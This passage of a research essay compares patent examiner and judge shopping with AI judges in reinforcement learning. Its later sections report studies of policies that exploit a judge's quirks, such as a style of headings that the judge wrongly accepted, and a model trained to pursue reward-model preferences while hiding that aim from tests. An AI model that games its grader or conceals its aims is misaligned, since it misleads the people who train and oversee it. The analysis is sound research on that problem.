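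0.29 × 2 + 0.19 × 1.5 ≈ 0.9 percentage points

The first term comes from reversed refusals and the second from challenged patents. In the same data, examiners' grant rates have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points.

This rough estimate is probably too low. Among examiners with at least four reversals, grant rates kept rising after each one, and strict examiners are presumably reversed more often. The possibility of an appeal may also restrain examiners who have never been reversed, which comparing examiners before and after a reversal cannot show. But even if the effect were several times larger, most of the differences between examiners would remain.

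Appeals probably raise the overall grant rate more than they narrow the differences. In fiscal 2017 the board decided more than 14,000 appeals from refusals but only about 1,500 challenges to patents. The median cost of an appeal to an applicant was less than $10,000, while a challenge cost each side up to $350,000 if it went through a further appeal. Some strict units may not have changed even when the board reversed them. IPWatchdog repeats a patent attorney's account of a business-method supervisor who admitted granting patents only when the board ordered it. In such a unit, reversals would correct individual refusals without making examiners less likely to refuse other applications.

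Frakes and Wasserman's timing result suggests that examiners become more generous once an applicant appeals, before the board has ruled. A company with many applications before the same examiner might therefore gain from appealing even a correct refusal, if the examiner then goes easier on the rest. An individual inventor with one application would pay for the appeal without getting this further benefit. Frakes and Wasserman did not study whether applicants exploit appeals.

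Their main recommendation is to focus more of the office's internal quality checks on the quarter of examiners who grant most often. Applicants could not escape these checks by changing their wording, as they could with the class 705 review. This would also cost less than reviewing everyone. But the office would need a fair measure of leniency. Otherwise, examiners who specialize in subclasses where most inventions deserve patents would face more checks for no good reason, and might start refusing good applications to avoid them.

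### More time for each application

In an earlier study, published in 2017, Frakes and Wasserman used 1.4 million applications to measure the effect of examination time. They followed individual examiners through promotions, which reduce the hours allotted to each application. As their time shrank, examiners searched less and granted more. An examiner's temperament or hiring year cannot explain this change, because the study compares each examiner with their own earlier work. Growing experience could, but examiners reach each grade after different numbers of years, so a researcher can separate the effect of experience from that of reduced time.

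This gives a reason for the high grant rates that Lemley and Sampat found among senior examiners. It also counts against trying to improve decisions by persuading examiners to stay longer. Lemley (2012), in *Fixing the Patent Office*, notes that the median examiner in one study had been at the office for just over three years. Patent lawyers often complain about this turnover, but Lemley argues that keeping examiners longer might lead to more bad patents unless the office also changes their workload or the culture they absorb.

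There is a more favorable explanation of senior examiners' behavior. *Empirical Essays in Innovation Economics* (Wilson-deGrazia, 2019) includes a study, written with Pairolero and Teodorescu, of applications that examiners allow in the first office action. Often the examiner has already proposed changes to the claims, obtained the applicant's agreement and written them into the application as an "examiner's amendment", so such an allowance is not necessarily a rubber stamp. With the fishing lure, the examiner might phone the attorney, suggest adding the spring, and allow the claim without ever sending a rejection.

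The study finds that examiners learn to do this with experience, and that this learning explains most of the rise in first-action allowances with seniority. To check quality, it compares the change in the number and length of independent claims in these cases with the change in cases that went through one rejection, and concludes that the practice does not sacrifice quality. This weakens Lemley and Sampat's argument that an examiner who grants a patent at the first action has negotiated nothing.

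The Wilson-deGrazia study doesn't refute the finding about time. Senior examiners may be both more skilled at negotiating and too short of time to search properly, and an examiner can negotiate a sensible amendment after an inadequate search. First-action allowances are also only part of all grants, and the study itself finds a difference in examination quality between junior examiners and those at the senior GS-14 grade. Wilson-deGrazia did much of the work while employed at the patent office, which gave access to internal data but also a connection to the institution under study.

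If time pressure causes part of the gap between junior and senior examiners, giving both the same hours should narrow it. This could remove at most the difference of about 11 percentage points that Lemley and Sampat found between beginners and veterans, and learning probably accounts for some of that. Equal hours would not reduce differences between examiners of the same grade. Extra hours for everyone would probably reduce grants, but strict examiners might use them to find more reasons to refuse, which would leave the gap between strict and lenient examiners as wide as before. The research on promotions can't settle this because it measures how each examiner's work changes under different time limits, not how much examiners differ from one another.

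More time should make it harder for applicants to exploit examiners by overloading them. An applicant gains less from sending 300 references, or from rewriting every claim after the first rejection, if the examiner has time to read them. Extra hours would help against these tactics even if examiners differed as much as before. Neither the promotion study nor the work on examiner's amendments measures how often applicants use such tactics or how much they gain.

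The main argument against more examination time is that most of it would be wasted, because few patents are ever licensed or litigated. Lemley has long argued that society does better to examine all applications quickly and spend money on the few that end up in court. Funding is also an obstacle, because application fees do not cover the cost of examination, and the office makes up the difference with fees that owners pay to keep their patents in force. If examiners use the extra time to refuse more applications, the office will later collect fewer of these fees and have less money for examination.

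### Three examiners instead of one

The European Patent Office assigns each application to an examining division of three examiners. One of them normally does most of the work, including corresponding with the applicant, but the whole division decides whether to grant or refuse. Unlike the American second review, this arrangement covers refusals as well as grants, and every technology, so an applicant cannot avoid it by drafting an application to fall in a different class.

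Panels should reduce the differences between examiners, but how much depends on whether the other two members form their own opinions. Suppose individual examiners' grant rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the figure in Frakes and Wasserman's American data, and a panel's rate is a weighted average of what its members would do alone. If the lead examiner has weight w and the others share the rest equally, the standard deviation across panels is

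20 × √(w² + (1 − w)²/2)

With three equal votes, the spread falls to about 11.5 points. If the lead examiner has 80 percent of the influence, it falls only to about 16. The formula also holds only if the members' habits are unrelated. Colleagues who trained together and work on the same technology will tend to share habits, and averaging their votes cannot remove a mistake that all three make.

The comparisons of American and European decisions by Lemley and Sampat and by Schuster don't show how well panels work, because neither measures how consistent European examiners are. The two offices also have different laws and fees. A useful test would measure how much the outcomes of European applications in the same technology and year depended on who the lead examiner was, with the same corrections for luck and specialization as the American studies.

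A panel could make tailoring harder, because claims that suit one examiner's habits may not satisfy the other two. But an attorney who corresponds mainly with the lead examiner can still learn that examiner's preferences, which matter most if the other two usually defer.

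## Did new rules on assignment and refiling stop applicants choosing their examiner?

Checking examiners' decisions doesn't stop applicants from trying to get a lenient examiner. The patent office can act earlier by changing how it assigns applications and what happens when an applicant refiles.

### Assignment by serial number or queue

An art unit that assigns applications by the last digit of the serial number gives applicants almost no way to choose among its examiners. About 527,000 applications arrive each year, or roughly one every 14 seconds of the working day, so no attorney can time a filing to get a particular digit. Giving the oldest waiting application to whichever examiner finishes a case first is nearly as safe, because applicants can't see who is about to be free. Under either rule, timing citations, the tactic Barber and Diestre studied, no longer helps, but the wording of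 the application still determines the art unit.

Assigning examiners by lot would make less use of their expertise. Supervisors and examiners told Righi and Simcoe that technical knowledge was often among the main criteria for assigning a case, along with fairness to applicants, workload and what an examiner needed to learn. In their data, specialists granted patents less often and had applicants narrow their claims more. If that is because specialists know the prior art better, a chemistry unit that drew examiners by lot would search less well, and applicants with weak inventions would benefit whichever examiner they got.

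Random assignment would sacrifice less expertise in computing, where Righi and Simcoe found that examiners are more often generalists. But computing is also where attorneys try hardest to steer applications between art units, and a lottery within each unit would not prevent this. A lottery across units would, but it might send a method of pricing insurance to an examiner whose expertise is in network security.

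### Routing by software

The USPTO's automated routing looks for the examiner whose past work best fits the application, rather than choosing one at random. In Managing IP's *USPTO patent boss lays out big changes to exam times and routing*, the office's Drew Hirshfeld described building "a technological profile for every examiner" from the cases they had worked on. The software uses only those classification symbols that represent something the application claims, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2023). USPTO's *Routing and Docketing of Applications* says the software also weighs the backlog in each technology and whether the application continues an earlier one.

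The timing of citations should therefore no longer matter where software assigns applications, but it is unclear how much of the office that covers. Although the transition was paused, software still reroutes misclassified applications under a procedure that the USPTO revised in January 2024, which suggests that at least some units were using the software. A supervisor still normally chooses the examiner for design patents, which protect how a product looks.

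Software may also have ended one way of steering applications through wording. A commenter on IPWatchdog's 2020 article about avoiding business-method units recommended copying an art unit's official description into the part of the application that names its technical field, saying "you will pull that unit." That passage is not a claim, so it should now have little effect unless it changes how the contractor reads the claims. The claims now matter more. Law360's *6 Ways to Guide Applications Under New Patent Classification* tells attorneys that careful drafting, combined with knowledge of the newer classification system, can still direct an application to a particular art unit.

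Attorneys may be able to target examiners more precisely than before. Suppose an art unit has ten examiners, two of whom have handled most of the lures with moving weights. Under random assignment, each examiner has a one in ten chance of getting the next such lure. Software that matches applications to past work would favor those two, and the attorney can find their names on earlier patents. If one is lenient and the other strict, the attorney can look for a difference in what they usually examine and write claims that fit the lenient examiner's work. Another commenter on the 2020 article, who signed as an examiner, expected the new routing to make programs that predict art units useless, but thought vendors might rebuild them to target individual examiners.

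Such predictions are less reliable because the software assigns cases partly by how much work each examiner has waiting, which applicants cannot see. But each new case adds to an examiner's profile and makes the software more likely to assign that examiner similar cases, so examiners may become more specialized and easier to predict over time.

An examiner who thinks an application has the wrong classification must challenge it. If the challenge succeeds before the first office action, the software may send the application to someone else. Challenges can correct a contractor's mistake, but they won't stop an attorney from changing the classification by changing what the application claims. If the attorney leaves the billing step out of a claim to a vehicle charger, for example, the new classification is correct.

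### Filing again to get another examiner

Random assignment would not stop an applicant who could keep drawing. If a tenth of examiners were lenient and every refiled application went to a new examiner at random, the chance of reaching a lenient one within n attempts would be

1 − 0.9ⁿ

That is 41 percent after five attempts. The office usually prevents this by sending a continuation back to the examiner who handled the original, which also saves time because that examiner knows the invention. But an applicant who gets a lenient examiner once can keep that examiner for a whole family of patents based on the same description.

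Applicants still have ways to get a new examiner. The routing software gives weight to whether an application is a continuation, but the USPTO does not describe this as a fixed rule, so a continuation with very different claims might go to another examiner. The commenter who recommended copying art unit descriptions had also filed continuations-in-part, which add new material to the original description, to escape "a bad art unit and especially a bad examiner". But claims that depend on the new material do not get the earlier filing date, so more prior art counts against them.

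An applicant can also amend the claims before the first office action. If the amendment makes the classification wrong, the examiner is supposed to challenge it promptly, and the application may move to another examiner. After the first action, the office generally does not remove a classification used for routing, so an applicant who has received a harsh rejection is unlikely to get a new examiner by amending. Given the high turnover that Lemley described, the first examiner on a patent family that stays open for ten years may well leave during that time, but the applicant can't control when this happens or who takes over.

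### The 2025 fees

In January 2025 the USPTO introduced two fees for practices that add to examiners' work. An applicant now pays a total of $200 for more than 50 citations in an application, $500 for more than 100, and $800 for more than 200. A large company pays an extra $2,700 to file a continuation more than six years after the earliest filing date it relies on, or an extra $4,000 after more than nine years.

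Neither fee does much to stop applicants choosing their examiner. The fishing lure's attorney, who cites three patents at the start and two later, pays nothing extra. The citation fee targets overload, but it is small even for that purpose. A list of 300 references costs $800, while Tu put the average cost of answering a single rejection at about $3,000. The fee should have more effect on attorneys who cite everything out of caution, since they can save money by dropping a few marginal references. If they do, many lists should now stop just short of 50, 100 or 200 citations.

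An applicant looking for a new examiner would usually refile soon after a rejection, long before the continuation fee applies. If each application took the 25.5 months the office expects, the fee would first apply to the third continuation in a row. The fee mainly affects owners who keep a patent family open for years, perhaps because they like their examiner or want to see what competitors sell before writing more claims. If the patent is valuable, $2,700 is unlikely to stop them.

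Two other recent changes also do not affect applicants' ability to choose their examiner. The fiscal 2026 limits on interviews affect how much an applicant can learn from an examiner after assignment. In October 2025 the USPTO began a pilot in which applicants can pay for an AI search that lists up to ten relevant documents before examination starts. The search could reduce differences between examiners that come from how well they search, but not those that come from how they judge what they find.

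### One judge in Waco

Patent lawsuits provide the clearest measurement of what happens when people lose the choice of a decision-maker. A patent owner can sue in any federal district where the accused company is incorporated or has an established place of business. The Western District of Texas covers Austin and San Antonio, so many technology companies can be sued there. Plaintiffs could choose among its seven divisions. The Waco division had one judge, Alan Albright, so anyone who filed there got him. Albright, a former patent litigator, took office in September 2018 and publicly invited patent cases.

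Waco had been receiving about one patent case a month. By 2021 it had a quarter of all patent cases in the country, according to *Do Judicial Assignments Matter?* (Ganglmair, Helmers and Love, 2024). One attraction was speed, as Albright's standard schedule put a trial about 18 months after a case began. The patent office takes about as long to reconsider a patent's validity, and it often declined to do so when a trial would come first. This deprived defendants of a cheaper way to challenge the patent.

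On July 25, 2022, the district's chief judge ordered that new patent cases filed in Waco be randomly assigned among twelve judges, including Albright. Ganglmair and colleagues compared the district with other federal courts before and after the order. Albright's share of new cases in Waco fell from 100 percent to an average of 11 percent, and new filings fell 71 percent, from 76 a month to 22.

That drop is probably overstated. The court usually gave Albright a new case if he already had one from the same plaintiff over the same patent. Ganglmair and colleagues exclude these related cases from the later figure but seem to include them in the earlier one. Patent Progress' *New Case-Assignment Order Marks Next Step in Curbing Judge Shopping in Texas* (2024) reports that Albright received 189 cases in 2023, or 43 percent of Waco's total. That implies about 440 cases in Waco, or 37 a month, so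 total filings there fell by about half. The blog belongs to an industry association for technology companies, which also helped fund the study, but its figures here make the order look less effective.

Even a fall by half shows that many plaintiffs had come for the judge. In a simplified form of the model that Ganglmair and colleagues use, a plaintiff who has a case worth bringing files in Waco if

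ρ × b + k ≥ ω × (W_other − W_Waco)

Here ρ is the chance of getting Albright, b is the value of the lower risk of invalidation in Albright's court, k is the cost of moving to another court, ω is the chance of winning, and each W is what the plaintiff could win in a given court. With the paper's illustrative values (b = 0.0625, k = 0.05, ω = 0.5 and W_Waco = 1), plaintiffs who are certain of getting Albright leave only if they could win at least 22.5 percent more in another court. When ρ falls to 0.1, about 11 percent more is enough. Other plaintiffs stop suing, because their cases were worth bringing only before Albright.

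The model predicts that owners of valuable but weak patents would be most likely to leave. The data partly support this. Patents asserted after the order came from smaller international families, which suggests lower value, and had needed fewer requests for continued examination, which suggests fewer validity problems. But the grant rate of the examiner who had issued the patent made no significant difference.

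The order also let researchers compare Albright with colleagues who received similar cases. Among the randomly assigned cases, Albright scheduled trials about 212 days earlier than they did. Defendants in his cases were also less likely to argue that the patent covered something ineligible, presumably because they expected to lose. The size of the scheduling difference is uncertain, since eleven months earlier Ganglmair and colleagues had estimated it at 162 days, based on only 15 trial dates.

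### The exception for related cases

In the first seven months after the order, Albright still received nearly half of Waco's patent cases, according to Goodwin's *The Impact of New Patent Litigation Assignments* (2023). Sending related cases to one judge makes sense because a second judge would have to learn the same technology and might interpret the patent differently. But it also let plaintiffs who had chosen Albright before the order keep him for later related suits.

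In May 2024 a new chief judge made this harder. The Western District's *Order Assigning the Business of the Court* (2024) requires a party that wants to combine related cases to file a motion with "sufficient legal and factual justification". The party must file it with the judge who would lose the case, and that judge has less reason than Albright to favor a transfer to Albright's court.

A dispute soon arose over the inventor Ferid Allani's suits against Apple and Google in Waco. The lottery sent the Apple case to Albright and the Google case to another judge, as RPX's *Judge Albright’s Caseload Remained Slim in Q3 Due to Waco Assignment Order* describes. A plaintiff who sues several companies separately gets a draw for each suit. With twelve judges and five suits, the chance that at least one reaches Albright is 1 − (11/12)⁵, or about 35 percent. If related cases then automatically went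 to the same judge, one draw could put all five before him.

By the last quarter of 2024, Albright had only 1 percent of the country's patent caseload, according to RPX's *West Texas Reforms Trimmed Judge Albright’s Caseload in 2024* (2025). The May order may have contributed, but related cases would have become rarer anyway as the older disputes ended.

### Where the lawsuits went

Ganglmair and colleagues saw no clear increase in filings in other courts up to October 2023, and concluded that most of the missing suits were never filed. This is hard to reconcile with their suggestion, based on an earlier study by two of them, that about two-thirds of the missing suits probably went to other courts. Two-thirds of the estimated drop would be about 36 cases a month, which could be difficult to see in a graph when spread over dozens of courts whose filings vary from month to month.

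Some filings seem to have moved elsewhere soon after the order. Bloomberg Law's *West Texas Sees Patent Filings Plummet After Albright Dethroned* compares the first five weeks after the order with the same weeks in 2021. Filings in the Western District fell from 107 to fewer than 60, while the rest of the country gained at least 16. Lawyers expected Delaware to take most of the cases, but its filings also fell, from 103 to 86. Five weeks is too short to conclude much more.

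The order covered only Waco, and some plaintiffs later turned to another single-judge division in the same district. A week after the order took effect, David Counts, the only district judge in the Midland-Odessa division and also a former patent litigator, adopted rules based largely on Albright's. Counts had previously seen almost no patent cases. According to RPX, new suits before him in 2024 named 76 defendants, twice as many as the year before, and 95 percent of this litigation came from companies that assert patents without making products. That was still small compared with Waco, which had once averaged 76 cases a month. But by the third quarter of 2025, Counts ranked second in the country, according to RPX's *Judge Gilstrap Stayed on Top in Q3* (2025).

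The Eastern District of Texas had the largest increase. The law firm Finnegan reports that it received 1,245 new patent cases in 2025, nearly double the number two years earlier, and attributes this partly to the changes in the Western District. According to RPX's *Judge Gilstrap Was Still on Top in 2025* (2026), one of the Eastern District's judges, Rodney Gilstrap, handled 19 percent of the country's new patent litigation that year.

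The Waco order can't explain all of this, because much of the increase came more than a year later. The patent office had also become less willing to reconsider granted patents, which makes suing more attractive in any court. Patent Progress reports that the office's director, John Squires, turned down all of the first 34 requests he reviewed. But plaintiffs still preferred places where they could predict the judge. In the year from April 2025, three judges in one-judge divisions of Texas each received more patent cases than Albright, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Albright’s Exit to Reverberate Among Texas Patent Cases*.

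By then, the district had partly restored plaintiffs' ability to choose their judge. Albright began hearing cases in Austin in February 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *Patent Magnet Albright to Start Hearing Cases in Austin* (2025) reports that an administrative order gave Albright 40 percent of the civil and criminal cases filed there. Plaintiffs who wanted Albright now had a much better chance in Austin than under random assignment in Waco. That option ended when Albright left the bench in 2026.

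### Lessons for the patent office

After the Waco order, plaintiffs filing a new dispute in the Waco division could no longer choose their judge with near certainty. They could still do so for related cases until 2024, and throughout this period they could file in a neighboring division with only one judge. Assigning patent applications by serial number has similar limits. It stops applicants from choosing an examiner within an art unit, but they can still choose between art units, and an applicant who draws a lenient examiner can usually return to that examiner with continuations.

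If the patent office tightened its continuation rule, as the court did for related cases, and assigned each continuation to a new examiner at random, applicants could no longer stay with a lenient examiner. But those with a strict one could refile until they drew someone easier. The office could address both problems by leaving the case with the original examiner and having a second examiner, chosen at random, review any decision to allow a continuation. That would take more examiner time, and applicants could still steer the first assignment.

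There is much less evidence on the office's own reforms. The inspector general has audited the routing software, but nobody seems to have compared applicants' behavior before and after the software or the 2025 fees, as a study did for Waco. The interrupted switch to the software may make such a study possible. If some art units switched before others, researchers could check whether applicants in those units were the first to stop citing lenient examiners' patents, and whether they began to word their claims differently instead.

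## What does the patent record predict for AI judges, and where does the comparison fail?

A patent applicant can try to get a lenient examiner, tailor the claims or keep trying after a refusal, all without improving the invention. A simple model of how a grader arrives at a score helps show what each tactic exploits and which could work for a policy in training. The model is inferred from the patent findings, and none of the patent studies proposes it or applies it to AI judges.

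### A model of the score

Suppose grader j reads submission i, which has features x_i such as its length and wording. The score is

score = q_i + a_j + b_j(x_i) + e

Here q_i is the submission's quality under the standard, and a_j is the grader's leniency, which is positive for a generous grader. The term b_j(x_i) is this grader's reaction to this submission's features, and e is random variation between the grader's readings of the same submission. The grader accepts the submission if the score exceeds a threshold. The terms a_j, b_j(x_i) and e are the three kinds of disagreement that Kahneman and colleagues distinguish.

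Researchers who study exam marking use similar equations. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one to human and AI ratings of text summaries, with separate terms for a summary's quality and a rater's severity. The equation has no term for a particular rater's reaction to a particular summary, so those reactions end up in the error term.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured all four terms. Twelve AI judges each scored the same 977 Brazilian practice essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

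| Source of variation | Term | Share of variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Essay and its topic | q | 60.2% | 121 points |
| Judge's severity | a | 16.7% | 64 points |
| Judge's reaction to the essay or topic | b | 15.3% | 61 points |
| Repeated scoring by the same judge | e | 7.8% | 43 points |

The first row overstates how much of the variation is quality. It contains everything the twelve judges agreed on, so a quirk that all of them shared would count as quality. The judges' scores correlated with human scores at only 0.47 to 0.56. The human scores contain errors too, but with correlations this low, the judges could still share many mistakes.

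Patent examiners also seem to react to wording. *Unintended Negative Impacts of Promotional Language in Patent Evaluation* (2026) covers nearly 3 million US applications. Applications with more promotional language scored higher on objective measures of novelty, yet examiners rejected them more often. Applicants who praise their inventions may also claim too much, so the wording itself may not be the cause.

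A real application gets one examiner, but in *The Patent Lottery*, Jang, Zidny and colleagues (2026) had 14 simulated examiners decide the same 100 appealed cases. Each examiner was a language model with five numerical settings. Raising the strictness setting from 0.50 to 0.85 cut the share of favorable decisions from 41.6 to 8 percent, while no other setting changed it by more than 7 percentage points. That mostly confirms that the language model followed its instructions, which told strict examiners to reject when in doubt.

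The more surprising result came from a profile that combined several lenient settings. It reached 99.5 percent, although adding the separate effects predicts only about 55 percent. Adding them in log-odds, which allows for a threshold, still predicts only about 65 percent. A grader's tendencies may therefore reinforce each other. But this profile's prompt also described its legal style, unlike the prompts for the single-setting profiles, and that description may explain part of the excess.

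### What each tactic gains

Choosing a grader changes a_j. If severity follows a normal distribution, the most lenient of five graders is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the most lenient of ten is 1.54. Grant rates in Frakes and Wasserman's data had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, so a free choice among ten examiners would raise the same invention's chance of a grant by about 31 points. The same calculation roughly fits Sunkavalli's AI judges. It predicts that the most lenient of twelve would be 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, and the most lenient judge scored 1.85 standard deviations, or 118 points, above the average.

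Applicants can seldom choose their examiner freely. Well-timed citations only improve the odds of getting a lenient one, so applicants who use them gain much less than they would if they could choose.

Tailoring leaves the grader the same and changes the submission's features from x to x′. The gain is

b_j(x′) − b_j(x)

Testing many versions of an answer and keeping the best raises the expected score for the same statistical reason that choosing among graders does. If the grader's reactions to 1,000 versions were independent and normally distributed, the best version would gain 3.24 standard deviations on average. Versions of one answer resemble each other, so the real gain from a search of that size should be smaller. But the 61 points in the table come from essays that students wrote with no AI judge in mind. A search aimed at one judge may find features that have much larger effects and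 that no student would think of using.

Each resubmission draws a new value of e, and an applicant needs only one grant, so the refusals can be ignored. In Sunkavalli's data, the best of five scores from the same judge would be about 50 points above that judge's average for the essay. Patent applicants rarely rely on luck alone, because they also learn from each rejection what to change. Matcham and Schankerman (2023), in *Screening Property Rights for Innovation*, modeled this negotiation between applicants and examiners and estimated that limiting the number of rounds would strongly improve screening. This fits the view that repeated attempts help weak applications, but it does not separate the effect of luck from that of tailoring the application.

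Luck should help a policy much less than it helps an applicant, because training does not keep only the best verdict. If a judge accepts a poor answer by chance, training makes similar answers a little more likely, and later rejections reverse this. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a policy trained with 5 percent random noise in the verdicts ended with a true reward of 0.821, close to the control runs. At 15 and 30 percent noise, the true reward was 0.678 and 0.641. The noise wasted some of the training, but the policy did not learn to exploit it and was better than the noisy scores indicated. These results depend on limiting the size of each update, and without that limit the run with 15 percent noise collapsed to 0.083.

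Real judges' errors are less random. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained a policy to write short programs and used language models as judges. The policy's reward on validation problems peaked at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.900 when the verdicts were correct. Both judges recognized more than 90 percent of correct programs, but a larger share of the programs the smaller one accepted were incorrect. With one run per judge, the comparison can't show how much of the lost reward came from the number of mistakes and how much from a pattern in them.

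Severity matters less to a policy than to a patent applicant. GRPO cancels the judge's severity, a_j, if the judge gives a numerical score. If the judge answers only yes or no, severity still has some effect, because a lenient judge passes more bad answers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* includes a language-model verifier that was somewhat too strict but ranked answers nearly correctly, and its strictness did no measurable harm.

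### What a jury can remove

Suppose m judges score each answer and a developer uses the average. If each judge's reaction to features has variance σ², and the reactions of any two judges correlate at r, the variance of the average reaction is

σ² × [r + (1 − r)/m]

Averaging the scores of five independent judges would leave 20 percent of one judge's variance. With a correlation of 0.7 between judges, averaging five leaves 76 percent (0.7 + 0.3/5), and adding more judges cannot bring it below 70 percent. The standard deviation with five judges is only 13 percent lower than with one, so a search that gained 10 points against one judge would still gain about 8.7 against the jury. A feature that all five judges overrate equally raises the jury's score as much as it would raise a single judge's.

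A correlation of 0.7 is realistic for copies of one model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations between votes of 0.66 to 0.71 in juries that used one MiniMax model and 0.94 to 0.97 in juries that used one Qwen3 model. Correlations are lower in juries that mix models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average error correlation of 0.391 among nine judges from seven model families. By an equivalent formula, the nine were worth 2.18 independent judges. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had a correlation of 0.206 and were worth about 3.5.

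These correlations come from ordinary test questions. They may be higher or lower on answers a policy has learned to produce because they score well, which are the answers that matter for training. Developers often use a majority vote instead of an average, which changes the arithmetic but still lets through a mistake that most members make.

### Four predictions

Together with the patent findings, the model suggests four predictions that experiments could contradict.

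1. **With a fixed grader, unearned reward comes mainly from tailoring.** A policy should drift toward features that its judge overrates. The prediction fails if the policy's score rises only as fast as its correctness, even though it sometimes produces those features.
2. **Shared quirks survive a jury.** The prediction fails if a jury stops a policy from exploiting a pattern that most of its members accept.
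3. **Closing one route shifts effort to the next.** After the Waco order, more plaintiffs turned to a nearby division that also had a single judge. Similarly, a policy that can no longer use one faulty pattern should move to another. The prediction fails if blocking the pattern leaves the policy giving honest answers.
4. **Errors surface where nobody checks later.** Barber and Diestre found examiner shopping mainly where lawsuits were infrequent. A policy's remaining errors should be concentrated in kinds of answers that developers do not examine separately. The prediction fails if errors are about as common in the kinds they do examine.

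The prediction about tailoring is the most likely to hold, because when a policy can't choose its judge and luck averages out, there is little else to exploit. The prediction also matters for patent offices, where Schuster suggests AI could help standardize examination. Using a single AI examiner for every application would end examiner shopping, but it would also give every applicant a reason to study that examiner's quirks.

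The prediction about unchecked errors is less certain, because the cause would be different. A patent applicant can foresee a lawsuit and take more care, but a policy gets no information about checks outside its training. Its errors would collect in unchecked places mainly because developers find and correct the others.

One could also predict tailoring and the weakness of juries without patent studies, from the general principle that optimizing an imperfect measure exploits its imperfections. If experiments confirm these two predictions, they support the model more than they support the comparison with examiners. The prediction about shifting effort relies more on the patent record, where such shifts have happened repeatedly.

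### What tailoring costs

*InstructPatentGPT* (Lee, 2024) describes obtaining a patent as a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lee trained language models to write patent claims using several kinds of reward, including a reward model that learned to tell the claims of granted patents from those of published applications. After a language model was trained against this reward model on the natural-language-processing data, the share of its claims classified as granted rose from 52 to 84 percent. Lee warns that a real patent office might not grant those claims. The reward model may have learned little about merit, since granted claims in that dataset were also much longer, averaging 1,438 characters against 828 for claims in published applications.

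Another of Lee's experiments shows a difference between applicants and policies. The reward was the number of limiting terms, such as "wherein", because these narrow a claim and should make a grant more likely. After 454 training steps, a sample claim had three such terms and read fairly well. By step 3,699, one claim had 173, and by step 4,500 the reward had dropped to zero.

An attorney would have stopped long before that, because a claim with 173 limitations would cover almost nothing. An applicant wants a valuable patent, and each concession to the examiner reduces its value. A policy receives only the reward, which concessions to the judge don't reduce unless developers add a penalty. It may therefore take tailoring much further than any applicant would.

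Developers can restore some of the tradeoff involved in tailoring output to a grader. In *ToC* (2025), one language model edits patent claims and another plays the examiner, while a search looks for the edits that score best. The score includes how much of the claim's original scope remains, so the editing model can't raise it simply by giving up all of that scope. A more common method is to penalize a policy for moving too far from the model it started as, which limits tailoring but also useful learning.

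### Thousands of verdicts

A patent applicant receives far fewer verdicts than a model does in training. Lee cites a dataset of 4.4 million office actions on 2.2 million applications, an average of two per application. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) had a judge grade 76,800 answers in each training run. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) called their judge up to 30,720 times.

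The number of verdicts available limits which quirks can be found. Suppose a feature raises the chance of acceptance from 50 to 60 percent. Detecting this reliably from verdicts alone would require nearly 400 submissions with the feature and as many without. The median examiner in Feng and Jaravel's data had handled only 119 applications, too few to detect the effect reliably. The judge in Lyu and colleagues' experiments gave 256 verdicts per training step, so if half the answers had the feature, four steps would provide enough verdicts to detect it.

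Applicants get more information about each verdict, though, because examiners give reasons, while a policy usually gets only a number or a yes or no. So applicants should be better at answering an objection that an examiner can explain, and policies should be better at finding a quirk that nobody has noticed. A judge could seem reasonable to people who read a few of its verdicts and still have quirks that a policy would find.

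### No intention needed

The dispute over withheld citations was about what applicants knew and intended. Researchers who study a policy can leave that question aside, because training can tailor a policy's answers to the judge without any intent. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a case found by accident. According to the judge, one policy's accuracy on separate factual questions jumped from about 5 to 95 percent during training. Only 6.7 percent of the answers the judge marked correct contained the reference answer. The policy had picked up a style with headings, bullet points and bold type that the judge accepted.

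A model may also intend to exploit its judge. The AI company Anthropic deliberately trained a model to pursue whatever reward models favor, and the model hid this aim from automated tests. This shows that developers can train such an aim into a model, but not that ordinary training produces one. Intent makes no difference to the four predictions, because a researcher can compare the judge's verdicts with the correct answers without knowing why the policy produced its outputs.

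### Who chooses the judge?

A policy usually can't choose its judge, but its developers can, and their choice affects leniency more than accuracy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models grade 600 answers to difficult questions, using several prompts. The judges were right 96.5 percent of the time on average, but switching models changed the share of errors that were wrong acceptances, rather than wrong rejections, by up to 56.1 percentage points.

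A judge with average accuracy makes only about 21 errors in 600 answers, so the 56-point difference is about a dozen answers. It could still matter in training, where a policy may learn the kind of answer that led to those few errors and produce it thousands of times. The study also could not detect most errors that the judges shared, because for 553 of the 600 answers, the correct verdict was defined as the one that at least 90 percent of the judge designs gave.

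A developer who picked the judge that gave the policy the highest scores would be doing something close to examiner shopping, perhaps without realizing it. Developers can also change judges unintentionally. When Sunkavalli compared successive versions of the same judges, one update lowered scores by an average of 133 points.

### Checks after the verdict

Few patents face a challenge after they are granted. But litigated patents tend to be the valuable ones, and an applicant who expects a lawsuit has a reason to want claims that will survive it.

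Training has no such step by default. Once a judge has accepted an answer and the policy has been updated, nothing reverses the update if the answer later proves wrong. Lyu and colleagues ran a separate program that compared every answer with the correct one, but they used it only for measurement. It gave no reward, so the policy could not learn from it.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a deliberately simple task to show what happens without a later check. The policy has to turn six digits into a twelve-digit answer, but the verifier checks only the last two digits. An answer with only those two digits right earns the same reward as a fully correct one, so training does not favor correct answers. To reward the two differently, developers have to add audits that check the whole answer and feed the results back into training.

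## Which of a judge's quirks does a model in training learn to exploit?

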